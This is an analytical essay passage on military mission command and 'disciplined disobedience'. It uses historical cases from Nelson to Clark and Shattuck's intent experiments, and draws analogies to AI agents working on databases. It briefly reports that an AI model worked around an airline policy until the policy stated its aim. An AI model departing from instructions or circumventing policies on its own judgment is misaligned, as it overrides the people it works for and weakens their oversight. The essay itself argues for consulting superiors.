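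An earlier American manual contained a useful idea that later editions dropped. As Sonnenberger explains, staffs and subordinate commanders had to look out for "exceptional information". Commanders list the facts they most need to know, such as whether the enemy's reserve has moved. Exceptional information is a fact that the commander would have asked for on that list, had they foreseen the need for it. This would surely include an undefended crossing behind the enemy, but not a slightly drier path to the same bridge. The manual did not connect the idea to initiative, though it seems well suited to the purpose.

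The 2019 rules still appear to be in force. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), a list from the American army's command for Europe and Africa, dates the current manual on mission command to July 2019, though it records a new edition of the manual on operations from March 2025. The list is an unofficial draft, so it is only modest evidence. More recent publications deal mainly with other subjects. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), issued in October, organises land warfare around convergence, strike, close battle and endurance. A video from DVIDS, the American military's media service, presents a new doctrine note on replacing large headquarters with networks of smaller ones that are harder to find and destroy. This could indirectly affect when subordinates depart from orders, since they may find it harder to consult a headquarters that keeps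 moving and limits its radio signals.

Officers can disagree about mission command even where its wording has not changed. In 2020 Ryan Alexander, a U.S. Army major, counted five rewrites of one manual on the subject since 2003 and four of another, and blamed the revisions for confusion about how to apply it. General Stephen Townsend, who then ran the army's training and doctrine command, had acknowledged in an article that many leaders found mission command confusing and insincere. In the same article he called it "just good leadership", which Alexander considered an example of the confusion.

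### "Disciplined disobedience"

*Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports that General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, used the term "disciplined disobedience" for this idea in a May 2017 speech. Milley said that subordinates must know they are free to disobey a specific order or specified task to accomplish its purpose. He gave the example of an officer who is ordered to seize Hill 101 for the stated purpose of destroying the enemy, but sees that the enemy is on Hill 102. Milley said the officer should take Hill 102 and should not have to call back to ask.

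Milley had two reasons. He expected future units to be out of contact with their headquarters for long periods, so their leaders could not ask for instructions. He also thought that the army was too centralised and risk-averse, and that it specified everything a subordinate had to do, contrary to its own doctrine. Officers who have never made decisions unsupervised in peacetime are unlikely to make them well in a war.

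The reason about lost contact does not quite support the example. An officer on Hill 101 whose radio is dead meets the German conditions, so his decision need not be called disobedience. But Milley doesn't want him to call even if the radio works, which removes a condition that German doctrine treats as essential. The 2019 manual, published two years after the speech, is more cautious than the slogan.

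The example is also easier than most real cases, because Milley states the order's only purpose. Suppose the division also wanted Hill 101 because it overlooks the road supply trucks will use tomorrow. "Destroy the enemy" would then be a true but incomplete statement of the purpose, and the officer who went to Hill 102 would leave the road uncovered.

A lawyer might object that an officer who takes Hill 101 only when he agrees that it serves the purpose is treating the order as a suggestion, like Schauer's park keeper, who decides every case by the purpose of the rule. Defenders of mission command can reasonably answer that the commander stated a purpose and doctrine gives subordinates authority to adapt their tasks to it, so an officer who moves to Hill 102 is using authority that his superiors gave him. But if they are right, he has not disobeyed anyone, and the word "disobedience" in the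 slogan misdescribes what he did. The slogan can also mislead a lieutenant who remembers it but forgets the conditions on that authority.

Cohn, Margulies and Robinson (2019), in *What Discord Follows*, separate three arguments for disobedience that people often confuse. An officer might disobey because an order would defeat the mission, because it is immoral though perhaps legal, or because the officer thinks the policy behind it is wrong. They find the mission argument the least problematic and accept Milley's view at the tactical level, but they note that even there the argument's premises are open to question. It assumes that accomplishing the mission matters more than obedience and that the person nearest the action judges best, but armies have hierarchies partly because a broader view of the situation is sometimes more valuable.

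Cohn and colleagues mainly criticise Andrew Milburn, who had argued that mission command, taken to its logical conclusion, will sometimes require an officer to work out a higher purpose and perhaps redefine the mission. They reply that the parable of Hill 101 doesn't extend to disputes over a war's aims. The officer who moves to Hill 102 is still pursuing a goal that someone else had the right to set, whereas an officer who resists because he finds the war's aims incoherent is choosing the goal himself. In a democracy that choice belongs to elected civilians, even when the officer has proven tactical judgement.

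Michael Symanski, a retired American major general, makes the objection about coordination in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He doesn't mention Milley and mostly praises audacity, but he argues that a commander coordinates units through common doctrine and a current order, so a subordinate who departs from the order can leave the commander badly confused about what is going on. "There is room for only one maverick at a time on the battlefield", he writes. In the Hill 101 example, suppose two neighbouring companies each notice the enemy on Hill 102, and each correctly concludes that the commander would want someone to attack it. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but if both companies go without knowing about the other, they may fire on each other as they arrive from different sides, and nobody is left where the commander expects to find them.

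Symanski observes that a general can now watch a battle through a squad leader's helmet camera, and thinks that centralised knowledge tends to centralise decisions. Milley expects an enemy to cut the communication links this requires, and Symanski also expects the screens to go black in a war against an equal opponent. If the links hold, the case for acting without asking weakens, because the superior may see as much as the subordinate and can answer at once.

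### How much control the operation needs

Doctrine addresses the coordination problem by varying the subordinate's latitude from one operation to the next. Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders should allow as much freedom as acceptable risk permits. They consider how closely units must synchronise their actions, how well trained and cohesive the unit is, and how much they and their subordinates trust and understand each other. They also consider legal or ethical ambiguity, the enemy's capabilities, and the constraints that higher headquarters impose.

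A breach needs tight control. Engineers clear a lane through a minefield while other units lay smoke and fire on the defenders, and the assault force has to pass through before the smoke clears. A company that spots a better place to cross can make little use of it, because the lane, the smoke and the covering fire are somewhere else. Air assaults and river crossings under threat also need tight control. But in a pursuit, units chase a retreating enemy over open country and depend less on one another's timing. Detailed coordination there mostly wastes chances, since the enemy will be gone by the time headquarters approves the route.

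A single operation can give some units discretion and hold others to strict orders. The German army's plan for attacking trench systems, published in January 1918, had the assault infantry bypass strongpoints and push on at their own discretion, but kept artillery fire short, precise and under central control. Discretion was more dangerous in the artillery, since a battery that chose a different target could have killed its own infantry, whereas a squad that chose a different gap in the wire mostly risked itself.

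Under American doctrine, subordinates are expected to deal with unexpected problems even in a highly controlled operation, and to pursue the commander's intent when an order no longer makes sense in practice. Departing from the plan has more serious consequences in such an operation, so subordinates need a better reason to do it.

Work on a live database can be divided in the same way. Changing the last table resembles the breach, because other programs read from it and colleagues have planned their work around the script. Finding out why the script failed is closer to the pursuit, because the agent can read logs and test ideas on a copy in any order without disrupting anyone's work. A user who wants tight control can tell the agent to stop at the first error. Without that instruction, the agent has to judge how much freedom it has at each step by how much other work depends on that step.

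## What happened when officers departed from orders, or obeyed orders they doubted?

In five of the following six cases, an officer departed from his orders or acted ahead of them. In the sixth, an officer carried out an order that he and his staff thought would cause a collision, and it did.

### Nelson at Copenhagen, 1801

In 1801 Denmark belonged to a Russian-led league of northern states that resisted British searches of neutral ships. History of War's *Battle of Copenhagen, 2 April 1801* explains that Britain regarded cutting off an enemy's trade as a legitimate part of war, while most neutral states thought their flag should protect their ships. The British government sent Admiral Sir Hyde Parker, with Horatio Nelson as his second-in-command, to detach Denmark from the league by negotiation or by force. Nelson had little patience with negotiation. Times Higher Education's *Why Nelson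 should have deployed his good eye* quotes him as saying, "A fleet of British ships of war are the best negotiators in Europe".

On 2 April Nelson attacked the Danish ships moored in front of Copenhagen, while Parker waited with the rest of the fleet several miles to the north. Three of Nelson's ships ran aground. According to *I really did not see the signal!*, a popular account of the battle, Parker saw two ships flying distress signals early in the afternoon. He then hoisted signal No. 39, which ordered Nelson to break off the action.

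Nelson was close enough to see that the Danes were suffering too. He also knew that his damaged ships would have to leave through a narrow, shallow channel, past a battery that was still firing. He could not explain this to Parker, because flags carried only set messages and a boat would have taken too long. When his signal lieutenant, Frederick Langford, asked whether to pass No. 39 on to the other ships, Nelson refused. He had the signal acknowledged, so Parker knew he had seen it, and he kept his own signal for closer action flying.

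The telescope story is less certain. In the familiar version, which an article in Welsh Journals repeats, Nelson reminds his captain, Thomas Foley, that he has only one eye and "a right to be blind sometimes", then puts the telescope to his blind eye and says he can't see the signal. The story comes mainly from William Stewart, an army officer who was on deck with Nelson, and the public read it only after Nelson's death. Even if it is true, Nelson was joking for the people nearby, not trying to deceive Parker.

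What Parker meant by the signal matters more. The Naval Historical Society of Australia calls it "permissive", which would mean it allowed Nelson to withdraw but didn't order him to, in which case he didn't disobey by fighting on. Some evidence supports this. In Robert Southey's 1813 biography of Nelson, Parker explains that Nelson would ignore the signal if he was winning and could use it as an excuse for retreating if he wasn't. Parker's chaplain also recalled that the two admirals had arranged something of the kind beforehand.

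But if Parker wanted to give Nelson a choice, he used the wrong signal. No. 39 had no optional form, and Parker addressed it to the whole force. Captain Edward Riou, whose frigates were fighting at the end of the line nearest Parker, took it as an order and withdrew. A Danish shot killed him as his ship turned away. Nelson's reported annoyance also makes a prior arrangement between him and Parker less likely.

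The Danish fire began to slacken at about half past one and had stopped along most of the line shortly before two. Nelson then sent a truce offer ashore, and an armistice followed. Nobody put him on trial. The government made him a viscount, recalled Parker within weeks and gave Nelson command of the fleet.

### Prince Friedrich Karl at Missunde, 1864

When Prussia and Austria went to war with Denmark in 1864, the main Danish fortifications ran across the duchy of Schleswig from the Schlei, a long, narrow inlet, towards the North Sea. The invaders planned to go round them by crossing the Schlei at the fortified town of Missunde or further east at Arnis. Sonnenberger recounts that Prince Friedrich Karl of Prussia, who commanded the corps on that flank, had the modest task for 2 February of securing an eight-kilometre gap between the Schlei and the next inlet.

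Friedrich Karl's corps was already there by nine in the morning, so he knew, as his superiors did not, that he had most of the day left. If he stopped, he would have to guard the gap in two directions, but if he pushed on, he might surprise the Danes into abandoning Missunde, which would let the allies get behind the fortifications. He attacked Missunde that day. Sonnenberger's account mentions no attempt to consult headquarters and no obstacle to doing so.

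The attack failed, with fewer than 200 casualties. The corps crossed at Arnis on 6 February instead, but by then the Danes had left their fortifications and most of their army had escaped.

The Prussian General Staff later published the prince's attack at Missunde as an example to follow. It conceded that the attack had failed but praised his "correct appreciation of conditions" and his enterprise. The praise is more striking because Moltke, the chief of that staff, had concluded in three essays before the attack that a crossing at Missunde would be very difficult, and later called it impossible. Sonnenberger thinks the General Staff wanted officers to use their initiative without fear of being judged in hindsight. That is plausible, though this failure was easy to forgive because the losses were small and the man responsible was the king's nephew.

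Friedrich Karl finished his task and started the next one early, which is closer to widening a task than to replacing the method in his orders. He also chose a crossing that was already in the plan.

### Steinmetz on the French frontier, 1870

Six years later, other people's initiative hindered Friedrich Karl. Moltke hoped to encircle a large French force close to the border. Friedrich Karl, now commanding the Prussian Second Army, was to hold the French in front while General Karl von Steinmetz brought the First Army round on the right to strike their flank and rear. On 3 August 1870 the royal headquarters telegraphed Steinmetz, telling him where to concentrate and that the two armies would fight the coming battle together.

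Steinmetz took the direct route to the French at Spicheren instead. His troops marched along roads that Moltke had reserved for the Second Army and cut its leading units off from its main body.

Steinmetz may have known more than Moltke about the French immediately in front of him, but unlike Moltke, he could not see how his march would affect the other armies. The telegraph worked, so he could have asked, but Sonnenberger does not mention that he did.

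The Prussians won at Spicheren on 6 August, losing about two men for every one the French lost. The victory spoiled the encirclement. Moltke began to assign roads and directions himself, which he did not usually do. Steinmetz responded by trying to hide the location of his headquarters. At Gravelotte on 18 August, he sent his army into a frontal attack before the decisive flanking movement had begun. Sonnenberger calls the result an unnecessary slaughter. Steinmetz lost his command the following month.

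The General Staff's published study was gentler on Steinmetz. It plainly criticized him only for the hidden headquarters, and it explained at length why Moltke had to give direct orders, almost as if Moltke needed excusing. Steinmetz also deserves some allowance for the middle of August. The telegram of 3 August was clear enough, but Sonnenberger considers the instructions Moltke sent him in mid-August very ambiguous.

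Steinmetz succeeded at his own level of command but did damage at the level above. An agent would do something similar if it finished its own database tables quickly by locking tables its colleagues needed.

### Camperdown and Victoria, 1893

On 22 June 1893 the British Mediterranean Fleet was steaming in two columns off Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon. Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon led one in HMS Victoria, and Rear-Admiral Albert Markham led the other in HMS Camperdown. Tryon wanted the fleet to reverse course in close formation before it anchored for the night, so he ordered both columns to turn towards each other.

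The columns were about 1,200 yards apart. A battleship using normal rudder needed about 800 yards to reverse course, so the leading ships needed 1,600 yards between them to avoid touching, and 2,000 to finish with the 400-yard gap that Tryon apparently wanted. When his officers raised the distance with him, he agreed to 1,600 yards, but he then signalled for 1,200 and curtly confirmed that figure when they queried it.

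Markham had no facts that Tryon lacked. He could do the same arithmetic, but he did not know what Tryon intended because Tryon liked to explain his manoeuvres afterwards. Markham delayed acknowledging the signal and thought of asking about it by semaphore. Tryon was well within signalling distance, but the fleet was heading for the shore. Tryon signalled to ask what Markham was waiting for, and Markham began the turn.

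Witnesses disagreed about Markham's state of mind. The Camperdown's navigating lieutenant testified that he, the captain and Markham had all been sure the turn was impossible. According to a cable report in Papers Past's *The Victoria Courtmartial*, he remembered Markham saying, "We have got to do it; Tryon means it", while sending the crew to collision stations. Markham told the court that he had felt no anxiety and had the fullest confidence in his commander. He had decided Tryon must intend to steer the Victoria round the outside of his own column. According to another report in Papers Past, he admitted under questioning that he had never seen such a manoeuvre.

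The Camperdown struck the Victoria, which sank in about a quarter of an hour, killing 358 men, including Tryon. He had ordered the first rescue boats away because he thought his ship would stay afloat. One captain ignored that order too, and his boats picked up more survivors than anyone else's.

A month earlier, Tryon had written a memorandum on this problem, and The Spectator, a London weekly, printed parts of it during the court-martial. If obeying an order literally would cause a collision with a friendly ship, captains were to avoid the danger, while "the object of the order should be attained if possible". Markham therefore had Tryon's written authority to refuse the order he doubted, but he told the court that he had not had the memorandum specifically in mind.

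The Camperdown's captain, Charles Johnstone, gave the best argument for obeying. He told the court that a competent commander has probably worked out his order, perhaps mathematically. If Tryon meant to circle outside the other column, any different movement by the Camperdown would have wrecked his plan and might have caused the collision that Markham feared. The Spectator's *The New Doctrine of Discipline* called this a final answer. It predicted that officers who felt free to review explicit orders would cause a hundred catastrophes for every one they prevented, and said the memorandum might prove a greater misfortune than the sinking.

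Tryon's exception allowed captains to override orders only in dangers that an officer could recognise without knowing what the admiral had in mind. The argument would be stronger if he had claimed a general right for them to do so. Johnstone's point justifies caution about swerving at the last moment, but it was no reason to start the turn before asking. Markham was also watching the Victoria's signals, which showed that she was turning with full rudder, so he could see that his theory was failing.

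*Foundering of H.M.S. Victoria* in the Taranaki Herald reported that Captain Gerard Noel thought the order impossible, signalled to the flagship to repeat it, and "hoped to the last" that Markham would disobey. The court blamed Tryon. It regretted that Markham had not sent his question, but held that blaming him for obeying a commander who was present would be fatal to the service. *The Victoria Disaster* in the Otago Witness reported that newspapers generally accepted the verdict but regretted that Markham had not dared to disobey.

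The Admiralty then ruled that Markham had no justification for assuming that the Victoria would go round him and should have acted much sooner. But it did not endorse disobedience, which pleased The Spectator. Officers who wanted a rule could reasonably feel that they still didn't have one. In July, before the inquiry, the Admiralty's spokesman in the House of Commons had declined to say whether a second-in-command could refuse an order that was bound to end in disaster. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows another member asking much the same question in December.

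### Sponeck at Kerch, 1941

In December 1941 Lieutenant General Hans Count von Sponeck was holding the Kerch peninsula, at the eastern end of the Crimea, with one German infantry division and some supporting units. He was there to protect the rear of Erich von Manstein's Eleventh Army while it besieged Sevastopol. Soviet troops landed near Kerch on 26 December. Sponeck's men contained the first landings, but he asked on the 26th and again on the 28th to withdraw to the isthmus of Parpatsch, where his division could hold a shorter line. Manstein refused both times.

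On 29 December a second Soviet force, of four divisions, landed at Feodosia, behind Sponeck and close to the isthmus. Only an engineer battalion and a few support troops opposed it. Sponeck saw that the landing force could cut him off and then threaten all of Eleventh Army. He ordered the retreat at once and informed Manstein, who ordered him to halt. Sonnenberger reports that Manstein's order never reached Sponeck's command post.

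Manstein later claimed that Sponeck's headquarters had broken the radio link on purpose to avoid another refusal. Eberhard Einbeck, Sponeck's operations officer, said contact was lost because the landing at Feodosia had destroyed the telephone exchange, the weather made radio unreliable, and the headquarters had too few sets to keep in touch while it moved about 100 kilometres. Sonnenberger considers the withdrawal entirely reasonable, but he relies heavily on Einbeck, who had taken part in the decision.

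Sponeck saved most of his men but lost much of their heavy equipment, and the Germans needed a major offensive the following May to retake the peninsula. Manstein dismissed him. A court under Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, sentenced him to death, and Hitler reduced the sentence to six years in prison. In July 1944, after the attempt on Hitler's life, Heinrich Himmler had him killed, although he could hardly have taken part in the plot from prison.

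Sponeck's trial is poor evidence of what German officers thought of his decision to retreat. Hitler had forbidden all retreats on 16 December and wanted to make an example of someone. Before the hearing, Göring told one of the judges about the death sentence and the pardon, but not about the facts of the case. Sponeck's command had not received Hitler's order when he decided to retreat.

Sponeck's lawyer put the professional question better than the court did, by asking what the situation had been when Manstein refused permission, how it had changed by the time Sponeck withdrew, and whether Sponeck could assume that withdrawing fitted his commander's general plan. These questions concerned what Sponeck knew on 29 December, so the answers did not depend on how the retreat turned out. Manstein wrote after the war that he had often acted against directives himself and conceded the same right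 to his subordinates. The concession was generous, but he wrote it partly to explain his own conduct to a new audience.

After the war, the West German armed forces named a barracks after Sponeck. The military dropped the name after the historian Erik Grimmer-Solem tied him to war crimes committed by the division he had led earlier in 1941. His decision to withdraw his troops may still have been sound, but we can infer little about his conscience from it.

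### Clark's turn towards Rome, 1944

In May 1944 the Allies attacked the German line south of Rome while an American corps waited behind that line in a beachhead at Anzio, on the coast. Harold Alexander, the British general commanding the Allied armies in Italy, ordered the corps to break out towards Valmontone, a town on one of the main roads the German Tenth Army would need for its retreat. He wanted to trap that army and expected Rome to fall as a result.

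The corps belonged to the US Fifth Army under General Mark Clark. On 25 May, with the breakout going well, Clark ordered most of it to turn north-west towards Rome and left a smaller force to continue towards Valmontone. Lucian Truscott, the corps commander, was appalled. He asked to speak to Clark, couldn't reach him, and carried out the order. His position was similar to Markham's, although the order he received was only unwise, not suicidal.

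Clark had military reasons. The Germans had other roads north, so a force at Valmontone might not have trapped them, and the enemy still held the hills on his flank. Historians disagree about how good these reasons were. But Alexander knew the map as well as Clark did, and Clark could have made his case to him. Instead, Clark's chief of staff told Alexander about the change the next day, after the new attack had begun. Alexander accepted it and asked only for an assurance that the advance on Valmontone would continue.

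The new attack ran into prepared defences and stalled for several days. Fifth Army entered Rome on 4 June, and newspapers celebrated for less than two days before the Normandy landings. Much of the Tenth Army escaped and went on fighting in Italy. Clark was not punished, and by the end of the year he had succeeded Alexander as army group commander.

Alexander and Truscott criticised the turn in their memoirs. Clark was frank about his motive in his 1950 memoir. He wanted his army to take Rome before the British did and before the landings in France.

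### Which decisions pass on what was known at the time?

The German conditions allow an officer to deviate only if the situation has fundamentally changed, there is no time to consult, and he remains loyal to his superior's intent. Applying them to a British admiral of 1801 is a little unfair, but it makes the cases easier to compare.

| Officer | Had the basis of the order gone? | Could he consult in time? | Did his choice serve the superior's purpose? | What did he tell the superior? |
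|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | Partly: Parker thought the attack was failing | Hardly, with flags alone | Yes | Acknowledged the signal and visibly fought on |
| Friedrich Karl | No, he was ahead of schedule | Probably | Yes, a day early | Nothing beforehand, as far as is known |
| Steinmetz | No | Yes, by telegraph | No | Nothing beforehand, as far as is known |
| Markham (obeyed) | The order was unsafe from the start | Yes, briefly | No | Delayed his reply but never sent his question |
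| Sponeck | Yes, after the second landing | Disputed | Probably | Reported the retreat as he ordered it |
| Clark | No | Yes | Only in part | Had his staff report it once it had begun |

Sponeck comes closest to meeting every condition. Manstein had twice refused a withdrawal, but that was before the landing at Feodosia, which gave Sponeck a new reason to withdraw. But if his staff did break the radio link to avoid an answer, he fails, because an officer can't claim that his superior is out of reach when his own staff cut contact.

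Nelson probably passes as well, because withdrawing past the battery might have lost more ships than staying. That would have been true even if the battle had later gone badly. It was a better reason to keep fighting than the progress of the battle, since the Danish guns were only beginning to weaken when Parker hoisted the signal, and Nelson could have been wrong about how long they would last.

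Friedrich Karl fails the German test because nothing had undermined his orders. The American rule also covers golden opportunities, so it would probably excuse him, though Moltke's opinion of the crossing raises doubt about whether Missunde was one.

Of the six officers, only Markham obeyed, and he had the strongest case for not obeying. The danger was visible, and his commander had authorised captains to avoid it. He didn't need a plan of his own, since he could have held his course for another minute and queried the order. He had little time before reaching the shore, but a collision would have been worse than a reprimand or an untidy anchorage.

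Steinmetz and Clark fail for similar reasons. Each could have asked a superior who saw more of the campaign, and each gave up part of that superior's plan for an objective he preferred.

### Private aims

Both men could describe their choice in terms of the mission. Steinmetz was marching towards the enemy, which the Prussian army admired, and Clark was marching towards a city that Alexander also wanted. Neither description is false, so officers can easily use a broad purpose to excuse departing from orders.

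An outsider can rarely tell ambition from honest misjudgement, and perhaps the officer can't either. Clark may have wanted the glory and also believed the argument about the roads. Sonnenberger leaves open how far the independent Prussian and German commanders used incomplete information to construct a version of events that justified what they wanted to do for other reasons.

An officer's dealings with his superior are easier to observe than his motives. Steinmetz concealed the location of his headquarters, and Clark let Alexander find out when it was awkward to object. An officer who expects his superior to agree has little reason to hide or delay the news. Secrecy doesn't prove he expected an objection, since a busy or frightened staff can also forget to report. But a superior who learns about a change late, from an officer who could easily have mentioned it earlier, has good grounds for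 suspicion, even if the change worked.

People tend to stop being suspicious of disobedience when it succeeds. In May 1940 General Heinz Guderian, who commanded a German tank corps in France, ignored an order to halt. When his superior confronted him, he asked to be relieved, and was back in command within hours. He was then told to leave his command post where it was and send only strong reconnaissance forward. Instead he advanced with his corps, and used a telephone cable to reach his command post so that the German army's own radio monitors would not notice. This was at least as devious as anything Steinmetz did, but people usually describe it as bold.

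### Hindsight and the missing cases

Sonnenberger wanted a standard officers could apply beforehand, but concluded that the only lasting truth was that "success justifies all measures". Guderian and Erwin Rommel raced ahead of their supporting troops in 1940, and Rommel's division pushed a narrow corridor 120 kilometres deep with open flanks. Sonnenberger asks how historians would judge them if a French counterattack had cut their supply lines.

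During the German advance on Paris in 1914, General Alexander von Kluck changed direction on his own authority to strike a retreating French army. This exposed the whole advance to an attack from Paris, and when the attack came, the campaign failed. Critics have blamed Kluck ever since, although the same move had succeeded in a 1905 staff exercise that his chief of staff attended. Kluck's decision may have been worse than Guderian's, but the difference in their reputations is not good evidence that it was.

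The six cases only partly support Sonnenberger's conclusion. Nelson and Clark fit it, because both succeeded and were promoted. But Friedrich Karl was praised despite failing, Sponeck was sentenced to death after saving his division, and the court declined to blame Markham for obeying, though the results were terrible. In these three cases the verdict seems to have followed what the institution wanted from other officers. The General Staff wanted initiative, the Royal Navy wanted obedience, and Hitler wanted nobody to retreat. This makes contemporary verdicts even less useful as a guide to whether a decision was sound.

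A larger problem is that historians never hear of most cases. Sonnenberger wonders how many misjudged initiatives have gone untold for each celebrated one. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers depart from their orders 200 times, and that 80 of these departures help and 120 do harm. Instructors like good examples, so they write up a quarter of the helpful departures but only one in twenty of the harmful ones. The textbooks will then contain 20 successes and 6 failures. A cadet who reads them will conclude that officers who depart from orders are right more than three-quarters of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

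Some departures from orders go unnoticed even at the time. In August 1914 General Hermann von François attacked the Russians on the border of East Prussia against his superior's orders and without telling him. Army headquarters found out when his artillery asked for more ammunition. François won and suffered no consequences. If a smaller attack had failed without using up its shells, headquarters might never have known that anyone had disobeyed.

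The record also omits sensible refusals, because a disaster that an officer prevents leaves very little evidence. After the Victoria sank, Lord Charles Beresford and Sir Geoffrey Phipps Hornby, both senior naval officers, wrote to the *United Service Gazette* that Markham might have saved the ship by refusing to turn. They said he would then have faced a court-martial and received no sympathy, because nobody would have realised that he had prevented a catastrophe. They took this as a reason for unconditional obedience, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust the record.

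Tryon had ordered the same manoeuvre during exercises in 1890. Richard Tracey, the admiral leading the other column, withheld his acknowledgement until it was too late to turn, so the manoeuvre never took place. Tracey later sat on the court that tried the Victoria's survivors. Few people would know about his hesitation if another officer had not gone ahead with the manoeuvre three years later.

These six cases were chosen because people still argue about them, so they cannot show how often departing from orders helps, or whether officers should do it more or less often. All six officers were generals or admirals, who had more freedom and political protection than a captain or sergeant. Five of the six departed from or exceeded their orders, which is surely not a typical proportion.

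These cases can disprove some general claims. Friedrich Karl's case shows that an army can praise an initiative that fails. Steinmetz's case shows that a subordinate can win his battle and damage the campaign, and Markham's case shows that written permission to disobey may do nothing for an officer who has spent his career obeying. To find out how often departures help, an army would have to record doubts about orders as they arose, before anyone knew the result, and include the orders that officers went on to obey.

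## How accurately do people and AI agents infer what was intended?

In a small study for his 1995 doctorate, US Army officer Lawrence Shattuck examined how often subordinates whose plan has failed do what their commander would have wanted. The commanders judged that their subordinates did so about half the time. Shattuck recorded the decisions before the results were known, which is necessary to judge fairly whether officers are right to depart from orders.

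### Sixteen company commanders

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes an experiment in which four battalion commanders, with their staffs, each turned an order from the level above into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

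An investigator read all the orders and devised two disruptions for each battalion. In one, a company could not carry out its task but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the intent statement contained enough information to guide the choice.

Each battalion commander explained how he expected his company commanders to respond to disruptions. The company commanders were recorded on video thinking aloud as they worked through the same disruptions. The battalion commander then watched the tapes and judged whether their decisions matched his intent.

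Sixteen company commanders each responded to two disruptions, and their battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions, or 53%. The researchers thought this figure was too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander chose to stay put because he misread the situation, and staying put happened to be what his superior wanted. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the superior's own, but the superior accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Counting these six as mismatches lowers the match rate to 11 out of 32, or 34%.

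The lower figure, which people usually quote, may be too low. Keith Stewart, in a review in *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), a collection by defence researchers, points out that the battalion commanders seem to have compared each decision with the one they would have made themselves. A subordinate can choose a different course and still serve the intent, which is the point of giving him latitude. The three decisions "along the right lines" may have done this, and so may some of the 15 that the commanders rejected. If we remove only the three lucky matches, the rate is 44%.

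The sample is also small. Even if the 32 decisions were independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true match rate of about 20% to 52%. The decisions were not fully independent, since each officer made two and each group of four shared a superior. The experiment can't give a precise error rate for officers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a competent subordinate nearly always knows what the boss would want.

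Shattuck and Woods also looked at how the officers reasoned. Those who matched their commander began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the order and its intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent statement. Some misjudged how long a move would take, while others refused to act until they had more information. A few stuck to their assigned task while a crisis nearby endangered the whole battalion.

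Familiarity didn't seem to help much. The company commanders had served under their superior for anywhere from a week to 21 months, but Holder (2017) notes in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* that this made no significant difference. With 16 officers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, an agent with a long record of a user's past requests should not assume it can predict what the user wants when a plan fails.

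### Recognising what the commander does not want

A later exercise tested understanding of intent more directly. Stewart describes a multinational experiment in which more than 100 staff in several countries judged whether statements were true or false in light of the commander's intent. The commander helped write the statements and chose six to present on each of four days. In one analysis, participants were right 70% of the time. This is much higher than Shattuck's result, but guessing alone would score about 50% if true and false statements were equally common. In that case, a group that knew the answer to 40% of the statements and guessed the rest would also score about 70%.

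Staff at the sites where English was not the first language did worse, but were just as confident. Groups close to the commander in the organisation did better than the others. They were better at rejecting statements that did not reflect his intent, though no better at recognising what he wanted. Stewart suggests that rejecting such statements takes a deeper understanding, because commanders' orders concentrate on what they want.

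Agreement among subordinates is also weak evidence that they have understood their superior's intent. In an Australian exercise, three subordinate commanders ranked the possible responses to one scenario similarly, but their superior ranked them differently. Agreement among three copies of an agent may be similarly weak evidence of what the user intended, especially since the copies are probably more alike than three officers are.

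### What intent statements leave out

The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements that commanders wrote for their subordinates. The statements ranged from 21 to 484 words and often departed from the army's own guidance on what they should contain.

Klein's *Sources of Power* lists seven kinds of information that help someone understand a request: the purpose of the task, a picture of the desired result, the steps of the plan, the reasons for the plan, the key decisions that may come up, the outcomes to avoid (which Klein calls antigoals), and other constraints. In *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)*, an essay on Klein's work, executive coach Batista (2008) treats the list as a template, since not every request needs all seven. Batista adds that people often give too much information about the plan and too little about their goals.

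The evidence on military statements fits this. Klein cites a 1990 study by William Crain, who found that only 19% of intent statements mentioned the purpose of the mission. According to Stewart's review, Klein himself found antigoals in only five of 35 statements. Officers in an Australian survey rated antigoals the least important of eight possible features of an intent statement, and when researchers asked 103 British military personnel what a statement should include, nobody proposed anything similar to an antigoal.

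This may be a mistake. The staff who understood their commander best stood out by recognising what he did not want, which written statements usually omit. Commanders may leave it out because it seems too obvious. The user in the database example probably wouldn't think to write "and don't lose any customer records".

Shattuck and Woods found that the statements in their experiment often laid out a very specific route to the goal. Such a route, with contingency plans for the obstacles the commander expects, works until the subordinate meets one that nobody expected. The subordinate then needs to know which results would be acceptable, and more detail about the method doesn't provide that.

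### AI agents and missing reasons

An AI agent can fail in the same ways, but it may also not notice that anything is missing. If the user forgets to name the database, the agent can't connect to it and will probably ask. Forgetting to explain why they want the script is more dangerous, because the agent can carry on without running into anything that reveals the omission.

In the airline ticket case, Claude Opus 4.5 gave up its workaround once the policy stated its aim, which suggests that the model could follow the airline's intent when it was written down. But the case covers only a few tasks at an imaginary airline, so it can't provide a figure comparable to Shattuck's 34% or 53%.

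Clarifying questions can repair a vague request only if the agent notices the gap, decides to ask, asks about the right thing and uses the answer properly. Suppose an agent notices 60% of the important gaps, asks about half of those, and gets and correctly uses a helpful answer 90% of the time. It would repair only 27% of the gaps. Better questions would barely raise that figure, because the agent never asks about most of the gaps. Measuring how well an agent asks after telling it that something is missing would therefore make it look much better than it is.

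Nor is asking always a sign of good judgement. Some of Shattuck's company commanders wanted more information when they already had enough to act.

Shattuck's design would suit coding agents well. Researchers could have users write down privately what they want and why, give the agent only the ordinary request, and then make the stated method fail. Each user would say whether they would have done what the agent did and, separately, whether they find it acceptable. Shattuck's experiment seems to have combined these questions. The researchers should also read the agent's working, as Shattuck and Woods did with the officers' spoken reasoning, to find cases where it reached an acceptable result by luck.

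### Is ordinary language good enough for giving orders?

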